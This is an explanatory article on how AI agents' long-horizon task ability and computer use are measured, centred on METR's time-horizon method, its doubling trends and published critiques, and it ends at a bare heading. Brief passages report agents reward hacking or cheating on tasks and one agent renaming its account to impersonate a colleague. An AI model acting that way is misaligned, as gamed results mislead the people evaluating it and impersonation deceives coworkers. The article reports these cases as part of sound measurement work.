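# Long-horizon task ability and computer use in AI systems, and how they are measured

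## What are long-horizon task ability and computer use?

Long-horizon task ability is an AI system's capacity to finish a job whose later steps depend on earlier ones. Computer use is the capacity to operate ordinary software the way a person does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Both are abilities of agents. An agent is a large language model (a program that learns from a vast body of text to produce more text) that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again.

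Researchers began to measure these abilities separately because models were so uneven. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) that models outperformed experts on most exam-style problems. But the best agents could not carry out substantial projects alone or reliably do the work of a remote assistant. METR thought agents had more trouble stringing actions together than performing any one of them. Models were also weak at computer use. Anthropic introduced computer use for its Claude models in October 2024 and reported, in *Developing a computer use model*, a score of 14.9% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks on which people generally score 70–75%. By September 2026, the best agents tested in *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) scored 91.6% on a sample of OSWorld tasks.

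### From answering to acting

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an older kind of test, single-turn evaluation, which consists of a prompt, a response and a rule for grading the response. For example, an office worker pastes the text of an invoice and a spreadsheet row into the prompt and asks whether the amounts agree. The model replies that they don't, because the invoice lists €1,540 and the spreadsheet lists €1,450. The prompt contains all the information the model needs, and the reply doesn't alter the invoice or the spreadsheet.

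Now the worker asks an agent to do the whole errand, from finding the supplier's invoice to correcting the figure in the spreadsheet and emailing the result to a colleague. The agent starts with a screenshot of the desktop, opens the mail program and searches for the supplier. The next screenshot shows two invoices, the later one marked "revised", so the agent opens that one and reads the amount. It switches to the spreadsheet, clicks on a cell and types the amount. A new screenshot shows the number one row too low because the agent clicked the wrong cell, so it undoes the change and tries again. Then it saves the file, attaches it to a message and sends it.

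No step here is difficult, but each one depends on the ones before it. An agent that opens the unrevised invoice can do everything else correctly and still send the colleague a wrong number. If it attaches the file before saving, the colleague gets the old figure.

*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) gives a compact notation for the loop. Given the task *q* and the history *h* of everything seen and done so far, the agent picks an action *a*. The software *S* takes that action in its current state *s* and returns a new state *s′* and a new observation *o′*, written (*s′*, *o′*) = *S*(*s*, *a*). The observation is added to the history, and the loop repeats until the agent stops. A question-and-answer test has no *S*, so a model's answer cannot make the next question harder.

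A trajectory is the full record of observations and actions in one attempt. Graders often give more weight to the state of the world at the end. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent finishes by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the errand, the outcome is the number in the saved file and the message in the colleague's inbox.

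A model can't do any of this on its own. It needs a scaffold (many authors say "harness"), the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs the loop. As Anthropic points out, any test of an agent therefore tests the model and scaffold together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, however, uses "agent" to mean the model with its prompting and treats the scaffold separately.

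### What makes a task long

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from errors across repeated interactions. The invoice errand involves all three on a small scale, since the agent must remember the amount, save before attaching, and notice the misplaced click.

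METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* illustrates what such a definition leaves out. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people (or copies of a model) could each solve one without communicating. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they already tried.

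Like METR, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a successor to OSWorld, excludes tasks whose length comes from repetition or from joining unrelated jobs together. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is more permissive. One of its two ways of lengthening a task is to join several independent ones. It counts the combined length as the sum of the parts plus an overhead for switching between them and checking that work on one has not disturbed another. By METR's standard, only the overhead would make the combined task longer than its parts.

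A long task is also different from a long input. Chen and colleagues separate the two because the amount of text a model can take in at once depends on the model, while the number of actions needed depends on the task. A scaffold can help a model with a small context work through a long task by summarising as it goes, though the summaries may omit a detail that matters later.

### Counting the length

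Researchers put numbers on length by counting steps, elapsed time, tokens, changes to the outside world or human time, and these counts disagree.

The number of steps a task takes depends on the interface. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compared agents that worked through a phone's screen with agents that typed commands, on 45 tasks chosen to suit commands. The agents that typed commands used roughly half as many steps. What counts as a step also varies. Aggarwal and Welleck's agent could send up to 16 mouse and keyboard inputs before it looked at the screen again.

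Elapsed time has the same weakness. On 343 desktop tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026), Anthropic's command-line agent Claude Code averaged 141 seconds, while two agents working through the screen averaged 288 and 622 seconds. Elapsed time also includes delays from slow servers and graders, and several agents working in parallel do more in an hour than one does. For these reasons, *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) counts tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The count is reproducible with a fixed model and fixed settings, but an agent that rereads its growing history at every step uses more tokens without doing more work. Wang, Wen and colleagues point to runs of a simulated vending business that exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple.

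A run can also be described by its changes to the outside world, some of which nobody can undo. In one trajectory that Wang, Wen and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes. Only two of those actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and they were the ones that mattered. In the invoice errand, sending the email is the one action that is hard to undo. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* recommends that an agent ask the user immediately before it sends, deletes or pays for anything.

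Human time is how long a skilled person with little prior context takes to complete the task. The right comparison is a new hire or a freelancer, since somebody who already knew the project would be quicker. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Human time has the great advantage of not depending on any agent's behaviour. It differs from the time an AI needs, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR uses human time to define a model's time horizon, which is the human time of tasks at which it predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time. But human time is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a machine. XLANG Lab found that tasks people consider easy often remain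 hard for agents.

Most of the other counts are flawed because they grow when an agent does badly. A task's required length is the work that a competent attempt needs, while a run's realised length is the work that the agent actually did. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Wang, Bai and colleagues define required length as the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need to finish, and they put it at eight for buying a pair of wireless headphones under $200 on a website. An agent that takes fifty actions on a simple job because it keeps failing at one part has not done a long-horizon task.

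Working out how many steps a task requires is laborious. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) provides optimal trajectories, worked out by hand, for all 369 tasks in the original OSWorld. Even when agents succeed, they can take many more steps than necessary. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of short on-screen tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Flash completed 95.2% of tasks with one scaffold, but only 56.1% within the number of steps that a person used. The second figure overstates the agent's efficiency, because one step in that scaffold could include up to four actions.

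The clearest case comes from Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, who changed only how much a model reasoned before acting. Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 56.0 steps per OSWorld task and scored 33.6% at low effort, compared with 32.5 steps and 57.6% at medium effort. Some of the extra steps at low effort came from repeated attempts to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations when the agent could have typed it.

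### Computer use and its neighbours

Computer use means operating software through its interface, by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documents a version in which the model has 17 small tools, including ones for taking a screenshot, left-clicking, typing and zooming. To click, the model outputs a pair of coordinates, such as 512 across and 742 down. The developer's program performs the click, and a later screenshot shows the model what happened.

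The agent can also do the invoice task without using the screen. If the mail program accepts requests from other programs, the scaffold can make these available to the model as tool calls, so that the model can request every invoice from one supplier and receive a list. Or the agent can work at a command line, typing commands that search the mail folder and edit the file. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) notes that a screenshot holds more detail, while a command returns text and a code that marks success or failure. Commands are also more consequential and harder to reverse than actions on the screen. But using the screen works with more software, including old business programs that can't be operated any other way.

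*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that use the screen with agents that use commands on the same 440 desktop tasks, with the same starting states and final checks. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent completed 48.2%. Much of the gap arose because the available commands did not cover everything the tasks required. When the researchers added missing commands, the command-line figure rose to 69.3%. This is an upper bound, because they used their knowledge of the final checks to add the commands. The increase suggests that which route is easier depends partly on how well the commands are built.

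Many agents mix the routes. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude typically uses a command line and a text editor alongside computer use. A score from such a set-up therefore measures more than the ability to read screens and click.

### How the two abilities come apart

Length and interface vary independently, which gives four kinds of task.

| | On screen | In text |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | Correct one cell in an open spreadsheet | Solve a maths problem stated in full |
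| **Long** | File an expense claim across several programs | Debug a complex system from the command line |

The expense claim comes from OSWorld 2.0. The agent has to follow a PDF tutorial, use an old reimbursement portal, find the right amount in messy receipts, trace orders through email and a bank site, respond to a message that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim. Tasks in this benchmark take people a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the original OSWorld. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, including calls spent on mistakes.

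Two agents can score the same on short screen tasks and very differently on long ones. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest reported effort and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort both scored 91.6% on OSWorld. On OSWorld 2.0, with credit for partly finished tasks, Astra scored 76.9% and Flash 35.3%. Both benchmarks test screen work, but OSWorld 2.0 has longer tasks and also hides information and changes the situation midway.

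An AI system's success rate on the same tasks can depend on the interface it uses. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of tasks through the screen and 24.3% through commands, though gaps in the command set explain part of the difference.

### "Raw intelligence" and three meanings of "distinct"

When people say that a model has raw intelligence but can't do a job, by "raw intelligence" they usually mean success on short, self-contained problems, such as exam questions, puzzles and mathematics, where the prompt contains all the information needed and the task ends with the answer. This is a narrow definition of intelligence, but it is testable. Chen and colleagues' "horizon gap" is the difference between this single-step ability and what a system can reliably finish over many steps. Whether long-horizon ability and computer use are distinct from raw intelligence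 depends on what "distinct" means.

Two abilities are distinct by definition if a test of one can leave out the other. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes this approach, adapting psychologists' test batteries for people to test separate cognitive components of an AI system. By this standard, these abilities are clearly distinct, since solving an equation doesn't require a mouse. But the standard is easy to meet, and abilities that meet it can still predict each other rather well, as height and arm span do.

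The statistical sense concerns how well scores on one kind of test predict scores on another. Researchers can test many models on short problems, long tasks and screen work. If the short-problem score predicts the others almost perfectly, a single general factor accounts for most of the differences between models, and the extra tests add little. If models with equal short-problem scores differ widely on the other tests, those tests provide information that the short problems don't.

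Abilities may also differ in what causes or trains them. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute the recent gains in computer use to investments in training models to locate things on a screen, building practice environments, and making interaction faster. But they also observe that the same model now writes code, solves mathematics problems and operates computers. Anthropic likewise reported in 2024 that Claude needed special training to click accurately, but that training on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, generalised quickly. It described computer use as mainly a way for models to apply skills they already had.

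This causal sense can differ from the statistical one. If every developer adds screen training in the same year that it improves its models' mathematics, the two sets of scores will be correlated even though separate work raised each.

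## How is a time horizon measured, and what has it shown?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out METR's method for measuring time horizons. The researchers wanted a common scale because models quickly outgrow each new benchmark, which makes progress over several years hard to follow. A test that challenges Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) can't measure the ability of GPT-2 (2019), which would fail all of it. The time that tasks take humans can serve as a scale for both models, provided some of the tasks are very short.

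### Choosing the tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take a skilled person one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. Kwa and colleagues added 66 short tasks, each a single step in a programmer's work that takes one to 30 seconds. Without these short tasks, they would have had little to measure in models from before 2023.

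One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and a person needs about three seconds to pick "run.sh". A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, the agent receives example files in two formats, works out how to convert one into the other, and writes a program to do it. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30. Kwa and colleagues think a task has to take about an hour before it could be a small standalone commercial project.

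Many of the tasks belong to families of similar problems, and a large family could dominate the results. The researchers therefore weight each task by one divided by the square root of the size of its family. In a family of nine, each task counts for a third, so the whole family counts as three tasks.

### Timing people

The researchers collected more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. METR generally gives these people the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. Only successful attempts count towards a task's length, and on HCAST and RE-Bench people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks themselves.

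The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it successfully. For three people, this is the cube root of their times multiplied together. If they took one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is three hours and twenty minutes. One very slow person affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. The geometric mean also suits the next stage of the method, which uses the logarithm of the time, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms.

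A time horizon depends heavily on whose completion times are used. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At those ratios, a repair that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. This supports comparing the agents with people who are new to the code.

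### Running the agents

METR combines each model with a scaffold, which it picks beforehand using a separate set of practice tasks. It runs the resulting agent several times on every task, since the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The 2025 paper used eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. Each run has a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check the runs for reward hacking (earning a passing grade without doing the task as intended). A full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the testing software breaks and runs have to start again.

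Every run is scored as a pass or a fail, with no partial credit. Some tasks produce a continuous score, such as how much faster a program became, and for these the researchers set a pass mark at the level of human performance. On HCAST, the pass mark is the target that people were also trying to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score that people achieved in runs of seven to nine hours.

### Fitting the curve

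Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates, averaged across models. To turn this pattern into a horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that converts the length of a task into a probability of success:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the human time in minutes. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The number *a* is the model's log-odds on a one-minute task, and *b* is how much they fall each time the task length doubles. METR fits each model separately, choosing the *a* and *b* that make its observed passes and failures most probable.

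At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. So the 50% time horizon is the task length *t* at which *b* · log₂(*t*) equals *a*, which is 2 to the power *a*/*b*.

Suppose a model has a *b* of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 120 minutes, which makes *a* about 4.14. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, or odds of about 3.3 to 1 and a 77% chance of success. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so its log-odds are −1.2 and its chance of success is 23%.

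| Human time | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
| 16 hours | −1.8 | 14% |

The same curve gives a horizon at any other success rate. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings below 120 minutes, or about 24 minutes. To succeed four times out of five, the agent needs tasks about one-fifth as long. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

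Kwa and colleagues write the curve in terms of the horizon *h*, with the log-odds equal to β · (log *h* − log *t*). METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the resulting formula for the horizon at any success rate *p*, which is *h* · (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). With natural logarithms, β in the example is 0.6 divided by 0.693, or about 0.87, and the formula again gives 24 minutes at 80%, and 36 seconds at 99%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require a large number of very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

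The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. Item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from how test takers do on it, while METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans. This gives the horizon a unit that is easy to understand, but it assumes that difficulty for models rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this assumption fails between about 2 and 30 minutes.

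The researchers use a bootstrap to estimate how uncertain a horizon is. They draw random samples from the task families, then from the tasks within them, then from the runs of each task, and recompute the horizon each time. For the trend in the 2025 paper, they did this 10,000 times. The spread of the results gives a 95% confidence interval.

### What a horizon does not mean

An AI's time horizon describes how hard a task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI can work unattended for two hours, although people often read it that way. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so one might finish a task in two hours that would take a person eight. Another might repeat an easy operation for a week without supervision and have a horizon of only a few minutes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows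 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review thought people often misinterpreted METR's original graph because its measures were complicated.

The 50% success rate used to define a time horizon describes a mix of tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task may be close to zero or close to one. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. Retrying a task that the agent always fails is unlikely to help.

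The figure also does not apply to all kinds of work, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves differed, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Most jobs also involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. An AI system with an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks is therefore still well short of being able to do somebody's job for a day.

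### Seven months per doubling

The first version of METR's paper, in March 2025, reported a horizon of about 50 minutes for its leading example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A later version added OpenAI's o3, at about 110 minutes. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, so the horizon grew by a factor of 3,300 from GPT-2 to o3, or nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years.

To estimate the rate of progress, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which on such a graph means exponential growth. The doubling time was 207 days, about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate made almost no difference to the trend.

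The researchers had more confidence in the slope of this line than in any single horizon. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI systems, every model's horizon comes out too high, and the line moves up without becoming steeper. At seven months per doubling, even a tenfold error in the horizons would change the date when models reach a given horizon by only about two years.

The researchers also read failed runs to find out what had improved. In 12 of 31 failed runs, GPT-4 1106, an OpenAI model from late 2023, kept repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4 1106. The two sets of failures aren't quite comparable, because o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Still, the drop in repeated mistakes is large, and it fits the researchers'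 view that better recovery from errors was one of the main causes of longer horizons. They also credited logical reasoning, tool use and greater reliability.

The same paper tested whether the trend depended on METR's own tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to well-known open-source programs, the doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's suite. The researchers suspected that part of the difference came from SWE-bench Verified's time estimates, which assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. They also rated the longer METR tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is reassuring about the trend, though even the messier tasks were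 tidy compared with most real projects.

Kwa and colleagues calculated that if time horizons kept doubling every seven months, they would pass one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They already had a hint that horizons were growing faster than this, because o3's was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain.

### The enlarged suite

As horizons grew, METR soon ran short of difficult tasks. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

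METR then measured 14 models again. Most of the new horizons fell inside the old confidence intervals, but some moved a good deal.

| Model | Original suite, minutes | Enlarged suite, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Because time horizon estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The models themselves had not changed. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and acknowledged that it had no strict rule for deciding which tasks belonged in the suite. It had also switched testing software, but that explained a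 relatively small part of the change.

These doubling times imply very different growth in horizons over a year: about 3.4-fold at 207 days, almost sevenfold at 131 days, and about 17-fold at 89 days. The long-run doubling time barely changed, at 196 days, but METR calculated it using the old horizons of models from before 2023, which it had not retested. The January results therefore gave good reason to think that progress had sped up since 2023, but the new rate was much less certain.

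METR made a smaller correction in March 2026, after finding that its curve-fitting had mistakenly included a penalty term. Removing the term lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For a horizon that doubles every 131 days, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress.

### Above sixteen hours

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned against taking the number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noting that the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom. At 131 days per doubling, the time horizon of the best models would take around sixteen months to grow that much.

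The intervals widened because the suite was close to saturation, the point at which models score too high for a test to distinguish them. The curve gives a precise 50% horizon only when the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. With the *b* of 0.6 from the earlier example, a model with a 16-hour horizon should succeed on 65% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon on 77%. If all 31 of the long tasks took exactly eight hours, the first model would pass about 20 and the second about 24. A few faulty or unusually easy tasks could hide that four-task difference, even though the second model's horizon is twice as long.

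The lengths of these tasks were also less certain. METR had timed people successfully on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Better measurements are expensive, since a 30-hour task takes most of a person's working week and the attempt may still fail.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its graph, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. METR could tell that the best models had very long horizons but not how long, so a trend line through those points would have been of little use to readers. The notice was not evidence that models had stopped improving.

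### The November 2026 update

METR responded with a new set of harder tasks (TH2). It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

The old suite could not have supported a horizon of 27 hours, which is more than three eight-hour working days, because it had so few tasks of that length and models already passed many of them. The new tasks address this shortage. According to Newsroom America, METR estimated that they would take people far longer than the original ones, and METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse.

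A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, would make horizons grow tenfold in a year. This is nearly twice as fast as the seven-month trend in the original paper. It falls between the two January 2026 estimates, which were 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The update therefore supports the view that progress sped up around 2023 or 2024, but it gives no clear sign of further acceleration during 2026.

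The 27-hour figure and the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 come from different sets of tasks, so they do not show that the best horizon slightly more than doubled between February and November. The enlargement of the task set in January 2026 had already shown that changing the tasks can move a model's horizon by half.

The same caution applies to forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too conservative. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is close to her original prediction, but she made that prediction with the old suite in mind.

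The forecast in the 2025 paper now looks slow. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026, they would reach 167 hours in about September 2027, roughly nine months before the earliest date Kwa and colleagues calculated. METR would again need longer tasks to test whether the recent rate had held for those two or three doublings.

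## How far can time-horizon figures be trusted?

Reanalysis has changed METR's doubling times much less than its individual time horizons, since an error that affects every task equally leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error confined to the longest tasks matters more, because it changes the horizons of the newest models and barely affects those of older models. METR's timings are also weakest for the longest tasks.

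### The human times

METR's method treats the length of each task as exactly known. But according to Drew Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable human timing for 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, for instance because too few people had succeeded at them, and used an expert's estimate instead.

In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry estimated how far off the task lengths might be. He compared the times of people who had completed the same task and calculated that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. He also checked experts' estimates against tasks that people had completed, and found a factor of four. So a task that METR lists at eight hours based on an expert's estimate could take two hours or 32.

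Random errors of this size probably make the longest tasks in METR's suite look longer than they are, which inflates the horizons of the models that can do them. Similarly, if a nurse measures a hundred people carelessly, the tallest on her list will probably include some whose height she overstated. Barry tried to correct for this inflation by adding more noise to the task lengths, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. He warned against relying on the exact number, since he couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. In a simpler check, he counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, and recent horizons fell by only 10–15%.

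In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty in human times affects the doubling times, which changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress.

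The failed attempts that METR leaves out are also informative, because if someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken them longer than that. ErnestScribbler found that counting such failures raised horizons by 28–47%. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 paper, had already explained in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that METR left them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. He agreed that counting them would increase the estimated task lengths. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would add about 25%.

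METR, however, thinks its human times are probably too long, because its testers are new to every task. Kwa adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. METR can protect the trend by timing the same kind of people on every task, but timing another reasonable group would give different horizons.

Timing errors would distort the doubling time more if they grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, and asked METR for the data to check. Stronger people finish sooner, so the hard tasks would look too short relative to the easy ones, and METR would be understating growth. Kwa relays a related concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that if METR's estimates for the long tasks are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. This seems to be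 the most serious of the timing problems, and METR can settle it only by paying people to do more long tasks.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* questions the 50% standard and proposes comparing models with METR's human testers, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. A model's horizon would then be the longest task it completes more reliably than the testers do. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. METR plays down its data on human reliability because the testers had little incentive to finish long tasks. The essay argues that even an imperfect comparison with people reflects progress better than a fixed percentage. METR's position is stronger, because a tester who quits a long task early makes the model look superhuman even if the model hasn't improved.

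### The curve

Barry showed that METR's S-shaped curve can lower a model's time horizon when the model's results improve. He changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it had not actually done, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models occasionally do. Each such failure counts heavily against a steep curve, so the fitting procedure produces a flatter one. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has no tasks above 30 hours whose results could lower it. Without the short-task failures, the curve was steeper, so the 50% horizon fell while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

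Barry then tried curves that allow for occasional lapses on easy tasks, and curves with no fixed shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A version that gave every model the same slope best predicted results on task families left out of the fitting.

The 80% horizons are the less trustworthy of METR's two published series. Barry's alternatives mostly made them longer, but Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR had overstated them about tenfold. Kwa calls them something of an afterthought. Two numbers determine METR's whole curve, so an 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement of how reliable a model is. A model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because its new successes flatten the curve.

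All of these alternatives keep the idea that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian tested that idea on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, using item response theory, which works out the tasks' difficulty and the models' ability together from the pattern of who passed what. If strong models fail a ten-minute task that weak models were never likely to pass, the task is hard, however quickly people do it. Nguyen and Fithian write the relationship as

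log-odds of success = *α* − *β* · *θ*

where *α* is the model's ability, *θ* is the task's difficulty, and *β* is a slope that all the models share. METR's method in effect puts the logarithm of human time in place of *θ*. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine how *θ* depends on human time. They used a spline, a curve made of several smooth pieces joined end to end, and required only that difficulty never fall as human time rises.

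In one analysis of METR's task suite, difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. A half-hour task is on average only slightly harder for an AI than a two-minute one. So a model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

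The new curves predicted results on unseen task families better than the shared-slope curves on all 12 measures, though for most individual models the difference was within the margin of error. The change most affected models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and moved some of their horizons outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch mostly affects the earlier part of the trend and matters little for the latest horizons.

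METR's graph does seem to track how good models are at its tasks very well, even where the label in minutes is misleading. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates, the *α* values, and compared them with METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale. The two matched almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.996 (the maximum is 1). METR's horizons were closer to these abilities than to Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons.

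The pattern is less certain for tasks longer than those in the old suite, which need not follow it. If difficulty levelled off again somewhere above 30 hours, measured horizons would rise sharply with little real improvement in the models. If difficulty rose more steeply, growth in measured horizons would slow even while models kept getting better. A new set of longer tasks therefore needs its own check of how difficulty changes with length.

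### The ceiling

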